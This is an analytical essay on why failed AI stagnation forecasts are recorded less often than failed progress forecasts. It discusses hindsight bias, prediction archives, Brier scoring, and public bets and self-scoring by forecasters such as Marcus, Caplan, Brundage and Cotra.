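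Commentators and their critics can both look up published forecasts. In a February 2025 article in Fortune, Gary Marcus wrote of the gains from making models bigger that he "always knew it couldn't last forever". He could quote doubts he had published in 2022 as evidence that this wasn't hindsight bias. But in 2022 he had written that the field might already be reaching its limits. His later claim is easier to defend, because a prediction that something will not last forever can hardly fail.

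Hindsight also affects how people judge other forecasters. Fischhoff and Beyth describe an earlier experiment in which people who had learned how an event turned out tried to answer as though they didn't know. Their answers were closer to those of people who knew the outcome than to those of people who didn't. Fischhoff also found that people overestimate what others knew beforehand. After AI passes a test, a doubter may therefore look foolish even if the doubt was reasonable at the time.

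Forecasters who misremember their forecasts judge themselves more leniently, but audiences judge them more harshly when the outcome seems obvious in hindsight. Neither bias affects a forecaster's reputation much if nobody recorded the forecast, because no one can then compare it with what happened.

### What the archives contain

Patrick Grady's Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has 37 entries, listing the dates that prominent people gave for the arrival of AGI, superintelligence and the technological singularity, and for the collapse of large parts of the labor market. The earliest 19 entries, from 1958 to 2018, are all progress calls. Seventeen have failed and two are still open. The 19 include the investor Vinod Khosla's 2012 forecast that technology would replace 80% of what doctors do within a decade, and a 2015 statement by the head of Google's self-driving project that his team was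 working to ensure his 11-year-old son would not need a driver's license at 16. Stagnation calls fall outside the archive's subject because they give no date for anything to arrive.

Keenable's list of missed deadlines includes errors in either direction, but only from forecasts that set a deadline. It gives one failed forecast for each of 29 people. Twelve date from the past ten years, and 11 of those predicted too much progress. The exception is the roboticist Rodney Brooks's prediction that the popular press would be reporting the end of the deep learning era by 2020. Keenable's longer version includes all 44 failed forecasts that the search found, and the only other pessimist on it is Hubert Dreyfus.

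| Collection | Progress calls | Stagnation calls |
|---|---|---|
| The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, first 19 entries | 19 | 0 |
| Keenable, one forecast per person, past ten years | 11 | 1 |
| Keenable, every forecast found since 1950 | 42 | 2 |

Even the two stagnation calls are doubtful examples, because Brooks was predicting what newspapers would print and Dreyfus protested that he had only described the chess programs of 1965.

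The collections also overlap. Keenable cites Grady's archive for Hinton's forecast about radiologists, and McCreary's *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* lists the same forecasts by Simon and Minsky as the others do. Someone who consults all of them may mistake repeated accounts of a few famous failures for many independent ones.

These counts don't show that optimists are wrong more often than skeptics. Suppose 100 forecasts of progress and 100 forecasts of stagnation have failed, but 60 of the progress forecasts had dates and only five of the stagnation forecasts did. Someone who collects only dated forecasts would find 12 times as many mistakes by optimists.

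Few collections record skeptics' predictions. GISAXS's *Talk:AI predictions*, a wiki discussion page, lists the titles of three articles that Marcus published between 2022 and 2024 under a heading for skeptical predictions. According to the titles, deep learning is hitting a wall, still faces the same basic challenges, and shows signs of diminishing returns. None of the titles gives a deadline, so a reader of the list can't mark them right or wrong.

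### Why promises are easier to collect than denials

The preface to Grady's archive describes its contents as forecasts that "the calendar has since refuted". When someone promises an AI system by a certain date, anyone can check after the deadline whether it exists. A claim that AI will never do something has no deadline. It is proved wrong whenever a system does that thing, and somebody has to remember the claim to notice. A claim that AI is "hitting a wall" is even harder to grade, because people must first agree on how to measure progress and how slow it has to be to count as a wall.

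Skeptics may also make fewer forecasts. Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future of technology, suspected a "publication bias" in technology forecasts. People who think a technology is impossible or irrelevant don't answer questions about when it will arrive, and people who expect a very long wait may be too unsure of the date to state one. He was commenting on an industry other than AI, which had progressed more slowly than its forecasters hoped.

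An exchange from 1961 shows an AI skeptic behaving as Sandberg described. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who later chaired the committee on machine translation, gave a talk on the limits of early programs. John McCarthy told him that his picture was "almost completely false", and Marvin Minsky said he would bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. According to Muehlhauser, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and joked about people's fondness for predictions that nobody can prove false. He said, "I do not know what is going to happen." Pierce was right to doubt the optimists, but he made no forecast of his own that people could later credit or blame him for.

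AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives further reasons why early dates for human-level AI get more publicity than late ones. People who expect it within ten years have a more urgent reason to write about it than people who expect it in a hundred. People also tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share, which may be why "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work". And when two people disagree about a date, someone collecting forecasts may record only one side. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029, and a data set of AI forecasts recorded Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's.

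AI Impacts estimated the size of the bias by comparing public statements with surveys, in which people answer even if they have nothing striking to say. The median public statement put human-level AI less than a decade earlier than the median survey answer, which is a fairly small effect. The comparison does not show how many stagnation calls go unrecorded.

Jessica Taylor, who wrote in 2019 about the incentives for short timelines, grades AI forecasts every year, including casual remarks on social media. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded 12 forecasts about that year and found that nine overestimated progress. Taylor warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable near-term forecasts are more likely to expect impressive AI. Only two of the 12 forecasts were skeptical. Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks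 by the end of the year. Taylor predicted that AI would still fail at some word puzzles that people find easy, and marked that forecast wrong for underestimating progress.

Skeptics can attach dates to their forecasts. Taylor recorded a forecast, to be graded later, that AI will not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. Brooks phrases many of his forecasts as "no earlier than" a certain year. A commenter in the MetaFilter discussion *By March of 2023, it was clear that the next big thing* explains that these count as correct once the year passes without the event happening.

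Collectors who do record stagnation calls may grade them leniently. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) does not penalize people who said something would not happen for "cautious underestimates" unless they were clearly wrong about the direction. It rates Marcus's forecast that language models would hit a wall "partially correct", although it includes a note that making models bigger had continued to bring gains. It lists Yann LeCun's claim that current methods will not produce AGI as "pending", with no date for a final grade. By contrast, it rates Sam Altman's remark that AGI could be achieved by 2025 "wrong", although it records that he said only "could". This is one website's rule, and other graders may be more even-handed.

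### Hype that grew in memory

People may also exaggerate the failed predictions of progress that they remember. For the 2016 study, Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI, found the original sources of many famous predictions to read them in context, and considered how he would have reacted to them at the time. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate the best-known predictions, such as Simon's about machines doing any work a man can do.

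Most early publications about AI contained no forecast of how fast the field would advance. Muehlhauser thinks most early AI scientists may have been more skeptical than Simon and Minsky, but with less reason to write about it. If so, later readers have wrongly assumed that the most outspoken optimists were typical of the field.

The forecasts Muehlhauser examined also came from a narrow range of sources. Of the 65 predictions of human-level AI, 46 came from just three: five from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one person conducted in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with MIRI assembled the original collection, and Muehlhauser suspects that people with other social networks would have found different forecasts.

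Dreyfus's 1965 paper impressed Muehlhauser, but he wrote that he would never know what it was like to read it without knowing how the next 50 years turned out. He guessed that he might have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study in the 1960s, but would probably have been closer to doubters such as Pierce after more than 40.

With older technologies, people mostly remember the skeptics' mistakes. Simon Newcomb's doubts about flight and Clifford Stoll's about the internet are famous, while hardly anyone remembers the newspapers that promised a rocket to Mars in 1920. Those doubts look absurd now because airplanes and the internet succeeded, whereas Herbert Simon's and Marvin Minsky's promises look absurd because general intelligence did not arrive when they predicted. People seem to collect whichever forecasts currently look silliest. If so, they will record more failed stagnation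 calls as AI passes more of the limits that skeptics named. Dan Luu's review of Ed Zitron may be an early example.

### Testing the forgetting explanation

According to the forgetting explanation, few people notice when a stagnation call fails, so the author keeps their audience and predicts another stall. There is good evidence that some stagnation calls fail and that a few prominent skeptics, including Zitron, go on to make similar ones.

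It is much less clear whether few people notice the failures. According to the State of AI Report (2026), which grades its own forecasts every year, nobody checks most commentary about AI's next twelve months. The archives also contain almost no stagnation calls, which suggests that most failures leave no record. But people did notice the best-known ones, including Marcus's article about a wall and several of Zitron's forecasts. Nobody seems to have asked either writer's readers whether they know about these failures.

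The evidence that forecasters keep their audiences after being wrong comes mainly from Zitron's subscriber counts, and nobody has published a comparison of his readership before and after a particular failed forecast.

The hardest claim to establish is that forgetting causes the next forecast. A newsletter platform could test part of this by reminding a random half of a writer's subscribers of the writer's failed forecasts and comparing cancellations in the two halves. Kurzweil's case suggests that reminders might do little. Luu published a low score for Kurzweil's predictions in 2022, yet he reports that Kurzweil's own much higher figure is still treated as a "well-established fact". He thinks people don't care how the predictions turned out, and an archive can only help readers who care but have forgotten.

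The forecaster's own memory may matter more than the audience's. In Fischhoff and Beyth's experiment, students believed that 10% of the events they had given no chance had happened, along with 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But very few of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened, so they had forgotten most of their big surprises. Fischhoff and Beyth speculated that this makes bad judgment look good, so people go on forecasting badly. A skeptic who gave AI a 5% chance of passing a test that it then passed, but remembers saying 40%, sees little reason to be more careful next time. The experiment did not test whether the students' later forecasts suffered.

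### Other reasons to predict another stall

Part of the field does sometimes disappoint. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport describes how AI agents failed to become the digital employees the industry had promised for that year. Andrej Karpathy said the industry had been making "overpredictions" and that agents would take a decade. Marcus told Newport that the language models behind the agents would never be able to deliver on the promises.

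Someone who watched agents fail in 2025 had a sensible reason to expect slow progress, even though agents then improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index. Optimists' missed deadlines may therefore help produce new stagnation calls, since each one gives skeptics fresh evidence and a late ability looks much like one that will never come.

Sincere belief in a theory could also keep the forecasts coming. Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks do badly on anything too unlike their training data. Someone who believes this will expect each new model to reach its limits soon, whether or not readers remember the last forecast. Forgetting explains Marcus's case especially poorly, because he keeps reminding people of his 2022 article. In Fortune he recalled that the field had been "absolutely furious" with him for doubting that the gains would last.

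Readers may want to hear that AI is about to stall. Luu recommends whitequark, a less famous critic of AI, for well-reasoned arguments, but says that whitequark doesn't draw an audience like Zitron's. He suspects that Zitron's anger is part of the attraction. People who subscribe for the anger might stay even if they remembered every failed forecast.

Demand from readers could bring stagnation calls back even if every skeptic who was wrong lost their audience, because new writers with no failed forecasts would take their place. Repeated stagnation calls are therefore weak evidence that the people who made earlier ones escaped the consequences.

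The timing of stagnation calls would differ under each of these explanations. If disappointment drives the calls, they should become more common just after a promised system arrives late or performs badly. If theory drives them, the same people should make them at a steady rate, in good years and bad. If readers' demand drives them, they should increase when public hostility to AI increases, regardless of what the models can do. A researcher could check a large sample of dated articles for these patterns.

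Forgetting could keep failed predictions of progress coming in the same way, and optimists do repeat themselves. In Keenable's longer list, nine people made 23 of the 44 failed forecasts, and all nine expected too much progress. But journalists and archivists have recorded these failures more thoroughly than any skeptic's, and Musk, one of the nine, still announces new dates, so forecasters evidently can repeat mistakes that the public hasn't forgotten.

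Some forecasters give fewer dates, or none, after their forecasts fail. According to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed in 2001 that an AI able to improve itself would take off by 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He now refuses to say when AI will bring catastrophe, and Zitron made fewer dated predictions after some of his had failed. If other forecasters react in the same way, better archives could make forecasts harder to check without reducing their number.

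## Can bets, prediction markets and public scoring even out the costs?

An archive can record only what forecasters choose to say, and some stop giving dates after a few of their predictions fail. Bets and scoring systems are meant to elicit those dates. Two people who bet have to agree in advance on what would count as losing, and anyone who enters a forecasting tournament has to answer the question as written. This makes a failed prediction of stagnation as easy to spot as a failed prediction of progress. In the running example, making them equally easy to spot was enough to lower the threshold for predicting progress from 73% to 50%.

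### A score that ignores direction

With p for the stated probability and x for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the Brier score is

(p − x)².

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's record is the average over all their questions. The rule penalizes skeptics and optimists equally for equally confident errors. A skeptic who gives an ability a 5% chance and then sees it arrive scores (0.05 − 1)², or 0.9025, the same as an optimist who gives 95% to an ability that fails to arrive, (0.95 − 0)².

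The rule also makes honesty pay. Someone who privately thinks an ability has a 40% chance of arriving, and says so, scores 0.36 if it arrives and 0.16 if it doesn't. The expected score is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 0.24. If the same person says 5% to please skeptical readers, the expected score worsens to 0.4 × 0.9025 + 0.6 × 0.0025, or 0.3625. Writing q for the private belief, the expected score always comes to

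q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term depends on how uncertain the question is, and the forecaster can't change it. The second is the penalty for shading. It is the same for shading ten points up or down, and it is zero only when p equals q.

That penalty deters forecasters only as much as they care about the score. Suppose a writer's readers enjoy doubt, so the writer gains a little from every point taken off the stated probability. Let q be the probability the writer believes, g the gain from lowering the stated probability from 100% to 0%, and w the damage done by a Brier score of 1. The writer does best by announcing q − g/(2w). With g at 4 and w at 10, a writer who believes 40% says 20%. If readers cared four times as much about accuracy, w would be 40 and the writer would say 35%. If they never looked at scores, the writer could say 0% without any loss.

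Someone who doubts everything can also get a good score. The economist Bryan Caplan estimated in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies badly overpromise. If 5 in 100 succeed, someone who gave each a 5% chance would average 0.0475 without knowing anything about any of them. One of Caplan's readers objected that a person with this habit would be right at least 95% of the time but miss every technology that mattered. A forecaster who could narrow the field to ten candidates that included all five successes, and gave those ten 50% each and the rest 0%, would average 0.025. This forecaster is much more useful, but few readers would be impressed by a difference of about 0.02.

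### Bets between named people

Paul Ehrlich's lost bet on metals followed him for the rest of his life, and several people have made similar bets about AI. The most detailed is between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. Four are things an ordinary adult might do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game. Two need an expert, such as writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. The other four are at the limit of human ability and include writing "Pulitzer-caliber" books and making Nobel-caliber discoveries.

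If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if the chance that AI can do eight is above 91%, so someone who put that chance at 85% should still have taken Marcus's side. Marcus and Brundage therefore ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They have also promised to donate the same sums whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity and suffers any damage to their reputation from losing in public.

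Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collected forecasts from 54 people, who together gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in January 2025. The bet has a year left to run, and a panel of judges will have to decide what counts as Pulitzer caliber. The bettors have already made one task easier, that of turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it.

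Caplan's bet is simpler. After ChatGPT earned a D on his fall 2022 labor economics midterm, he bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029. The stake is $500, which Barnett paid in advance. Caplan will grade the exams himself, but Barnett can appeal to another economist.

Three months later, GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, an A that would have been the fourth-best mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that "Base rates have clearly failed me". He had thought that a C that year, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029, would be unsurprising. He did not concede the bet, because he still gave himself a 10% to 15% chance of winning through luck.

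Barnett had recently bet against rapid progress himself. In 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, challenged people who thought AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, offering even odds that no more than one of a list of milestones would occur before 2026. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists some of the milestones, including a score above 80% on every subject in a broad academic test and a training run on hardware that would cost $1 billion. Two people took the bet. By November 2022 Barnett expected to lose, and within three months he had bet against Caplan that progress would be rapid. He conceded the 2022 bet in March 2023 and Besiroglu conceded that December, both at least two years before the deadline.

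In the largest of these bets, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others have staked $60,000 on explosive economic growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and an ally, Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. The two sides settled the terms on X over two days. One clause excludes a rebound from a recession, and another requires the population figure to include only humans, in case statisticians start counting AI systems. Nobody has put the money aside. The document calls the bet "an honor commitment backed by reputation", so the bettors are risking their reputations on the bet and also relying on them to guarantee payment.

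The odds determine how much each bet says about what its backers believe:

| Betting on faster progress | Betting against | Chance above which the first side gains on average | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | Marcus | 91% | end of 2027 |
| Barnett | Caplan | about 50% | January 2029 |
| MacAskill and two others | Moll and Ho | 20% | end of 2033 |

MacAskill and his partners could all think explosive growth unlikely and still have good reason to bet on it. If it hasn't come by 2034, it will be inaccurate to say that they predicted it and were wrong, because they may have given it only a 25% chance. Brundage can't make the same defense, because he accepted odds that make sense only for someone who is nearly certain.

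Pessimists about the industry have bet too. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet of $5,000 from Remmelt against $25,000 from Marcus (not Gary Marcus). Remmelt would win if at least two of three figures fell below set levels by the end of 2026. Two of those levels were annual revenue of $400 million at Anthropic and $1.6 billion at OpenAI. In early 2026 a commenter on the post pointed out that Anthropic had already passed its level, with sales running at $14 billion a year in February. Marcus agreed that he had won and asked for payment. The criteria did not include share prices, so even a steep fall in AI stocks could not have won the bet for Remmelt.

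### Turning down a bet

In February 2026 Freddie deBoer, the essayist who had complained about weak arguments for AI's importance, offered a $5,000 bet to Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*. DeBoer would win if the American economy still looked normal on February 14, 2029. He said he chose economic measures because terms like AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly" (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*).

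DeBoer set 17 conditions and would lose if any one of them failed. *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, reprints them all. The conditions allow unemployment to rise as high as 18%, total output to fall by 30% or grow by 35%, and the stock market to lose 60% of its value. These limits sound very generous, but even if each condition had a 97% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance of all 17 holding would be only about 60%. Traders on Manifold put deBoer's chance of winning at 61%.

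Much of their doubt came from one condition, that no occupational category would lose half its jobs. Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* listed the conditions separately and gave that one a 71% chance, against about 85% for several others. DeBoer had not said whether he meant broad categories or narrow ones, such as translators, whose jobs one trader thought AI already threatened. He might therefore lose because translators were out of work in an otherwise ordinary economy, or win with unemployment at 17%, which nobody would call normal. A bet between the forecasters Vasco Grilo and David Manheim has a similar weakness, because a recession unrelated to AI could settle it in Manheim's favor. Grilo (2025), in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, will donate $2,000 if American unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027, and Manheim will donate $1,000 otherwise.

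Alexander proposed a ten-year bet instead, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), which summarizes an interview with deBoer and gives only his side. DeBoer saw this as typical of AI enthusiasts, who in his view make extravagant claims and then retreat to a longer deadline when asked to bet money. He was especially annoyed by Dario Amodei's forecast of mass job losses. The complaint would be fair against anyone who expects upheaval by 2029, but Alexander is not responsible for Amodei's forecast, and somebody who expects the upheaval in the 2030s has good reason to want a longer bet. The refusal did Alexander no visible harm, and in November he was still publishing essays on forecasting in the same newsletter.

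Elon Musk has been offered larger bets. In 2022 Wadhwa and Marcus offered to bet $500,000 against his view that AGI would arrive by 2029. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor named Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk does not appear to have accepted either bet. He would probably have lost the second, but $10 million means little to someone of his wealth. Marcus wanted a defeat that people would remember, and Musk avoided that by not taking part.

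People can also have good reasons for not betting. The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged those who worry about AI risk to say what investments follow from their fears. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that most of the investment advice he has had from such people was optimistic, such as buying shares in Nvidia. They think AI will transform the economy and that this might end in human extinction. Investors can profit if they are right about the economy, but nobody would be alive to collect on a bet on extinction. People who fear rapid progress and people who want it can therefore make the same financial bet, which tests their shared forecast of rapid progress but not their disagreement about its consequences.

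### Forecasters with published scores

Forecasting tournaments ask many people the same questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked superforecasters and subject experts about many future events. One was whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. According to the institute's later review of the tournament's accuracy, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

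Those two forecasts earn Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, so both groups did nearly as badly as the rule allows. The experts did a little better only because they were less sure. One question can't show which group understands AI better. But the superforecasters badly underestimated progress even though they had no product to sell or newsletter to write, which suggests that people can confidently predict stagnation without any reward for doing so. The institute reported results by group, so the 2.3% isn't attributed to any individual. In 2025 it started a standing panel of AI researchers, economists and other specialists who regularly answer new questions. Many of these questions are about events years away, so the panel's record is still short.

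Ajeya Cotra has publicly scored her own forecasts. In December 2024 she answered a survey about where AI would stand a year later, and she reviewed her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the best score rose from about 2% to about 24% a week after her forecast. She had also expected the combined yearly sales of three AI companies to rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but they reached $30.5 billion. The starting figure may have been too low, in which case her forecast was only somewhat too cautious.

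For 2026 she named five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she put at about 20%. Some people whose opinions she respected told her these forecasts were too high. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she conceded that another of her forecasts, about how long a programming task AI could handle, had been too low. In August she went through the ten tasks in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had beaten two Pokémon games, and several systems had earned perfect scores at that summer's olympiad, but AI had not planned a wedding. Overall she judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

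The roboticist Rodney Brooks shows that a skeptic can keep the same kind of record. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has reviewed them every January since. His "no earlier than" forecasts are honest and easy to check, but no one can show that they were too pessimistic until the event happens. Likewise, no one can show that an optimist's "by 2090" forecast was too optimistic until 2090.

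The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Most of the misses it describes predicted events too early. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer. By its own account, its worst recent miss was an underestimate, a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off.

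It does not attach probabilities to these forecasts, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, and a hit on a long shot counts the same as a hit on a near certainty. It says that predicting nothing unusual could have scored well. It also grades its own forecasts and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. Half of the latest ten forecasts were graded as partial hits.

Cotra and the State of AI Report have each reported errors in their own forecasts, including both overestimates and underestimates of AI progress. Keenable's longer list of failed forecasts consists almost entirely of predictions of progress. Forecasters who choose their questions in advance and report every result leave a more balanced record than people who search for failures years later. Self-scoring may therefore do more than archives to make skeptics' and optimists' mistakes equally visible, at least among the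 few forecasters who do it.

### Has a score changed anyone's standing?

Cotra is the best example of a forecaster who gained from a published record. Dylan Matthews cited her forecasts for 2025 when he explained why he changed his mind about AI. But he works for the organization that published her 2020 report, and he may have trusted her already.

Caplan's case is the closest to a reputation damaged by a bet. He was known for never having lost one, and in April 2023 The Guardian ran a story about his midterm, headlined *This economist won every bet he made on the future. Then he tested ChatGPT*. A commentator who had never made a bet could have been just as wrong about ChatGPT without attracting a headline. But Caplan told his readers about the result himself, within three months of making the bet, and an economist who reports evidence against his own position may gain as much respect as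 he loses.

Barnett and Besiroglu lost their bet clearly, publicly and early, but it is hard to connect the defeat with any loss of position. Barnett already expected to lose when he bet against Caplan, and he was still at Epoch AI then. The main visible effect of the first bet was on Barnett's opinion. He had written down in advance what would show that he was wrong, so he could hardly explain it away. Tetlock's experts misremembered what they had said about the Soviet Union, and a signed bet makes that kind of error much harder.

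Forecasters can also hurt their reputations by publishing their own scores. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the first year of *AI 2027*, they gave their critics a number to quote. Ed Zitron has issued no comparable grade, so his critics had to produce one, which his admirers could dismiss as the work of enemies. Scoring may therefore do the most damage to forecasters who were already careful, while careless ones are hurt only if somebody else scores them.

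All of this evidence comes from a handful of people whose audiences care about accuracy more than most. Nobody has compared a forecaster's readership, invitations or funding before and after a good or bad score. Readers who follow a writer because the writing makes them angry or hopeful may not mind a poor Brier score. If so, w in the earlier formula is close to zero for that writer, and the score has little effect.

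### Where scoring falls short

Nobody has to take part in bets, prediction markets or public scoring. A skeptic can say that AI is hitting a wall, and an executive can say that it could soon cure most diseases, without giving a probability that anyone could score. If the vaguest commentators on both sides stay out, the published scores will cover only the people who needed correcting least. If more people on one side stay out, that side will look more accurate than it is.

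People who do take part can still disagree about what happened. One of Cotra's five harder tasks for 2026 was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or computer science journal could publish. By August AI had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people told her that it couldn't yet explain its results well enough to write the papers by itself. She thought the forecast had been beaten "in spirit". If AI has done the five easier tasks and none of the other four harder ones by the end of December, her average score on the ten forecasts will depend on how the writing is judged. It would be 0.04 if the papers don't count and 0.10 if they do.

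Prediction markets have the same trouble, with money involved. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they cover few questions and are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". A trader can profit from reading those criteria closely without knowing anything about AI.

The questions people care about most also take the longest to answer. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Caplan will judge whether it has. The result will come too late to affect how much anyone trusts either man about AI in the 2020s. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in a RAND Corporation study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check its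 calibration. In the latest large survey they cite, researchers gave even odds that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047.

Forecasters can be scored sooner on short-term questions, such as next year's benchmark scores. But a forecaster who is right about benchmarks may still be wrong about AGI. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on benchmarks and too low on revenue, so even short-term questions about the same year can give opposite impressions of whether a forecaster expects too much.

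A market price is a collective guess about one outcome, not a score for any particular forecaster. Metaculus's 83% for Marcus covers one bet and none of his other claims. A price is useful as a record of what people believed before they knew the outcome, which protects a forecaster from hindsight. One market gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of appearing in 2024. Without that record, Marcus's critics could easily have said afterward that everyone saw the delay coming. The market's forecast has a Brier score of 0.58, but Marcus's can't be scored this way because he gave no number.

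A tournament that gives a prize or publicity only to the winner can bring shading back, because entrants then have the same reason as the *Wall Street Journal*'s economists to exaggerate their differences from everyone else. Organizers can avoid this by paying each entrant according to their own score, but journalists will still tend to write about whoever came first.

Cheap AI forecasts may make it easier to grade people who refuse to take part. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. According to Alexander, specialized AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and general-purpose models are about six months behind. When a commentator says that AI will never do something, an editor could get a probability from one of these systems that day and print it beside the claim. Years later, readers could see whether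 the commentator's prediction was more accurate than the AI's.

Somebody would still have to turn a vague claim into a question with a date. Researchers also don't yet know how well the systems do on unusual questions, and the effect of AI on society may be one of them. On Manifold, an automated trader running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 estimated deBoer's chance of winning his proposed bet at 85% to 90%, far above the market's 61%. Another trader replied that AI models consistently seem to rate it unlikely that AI will change life very much.
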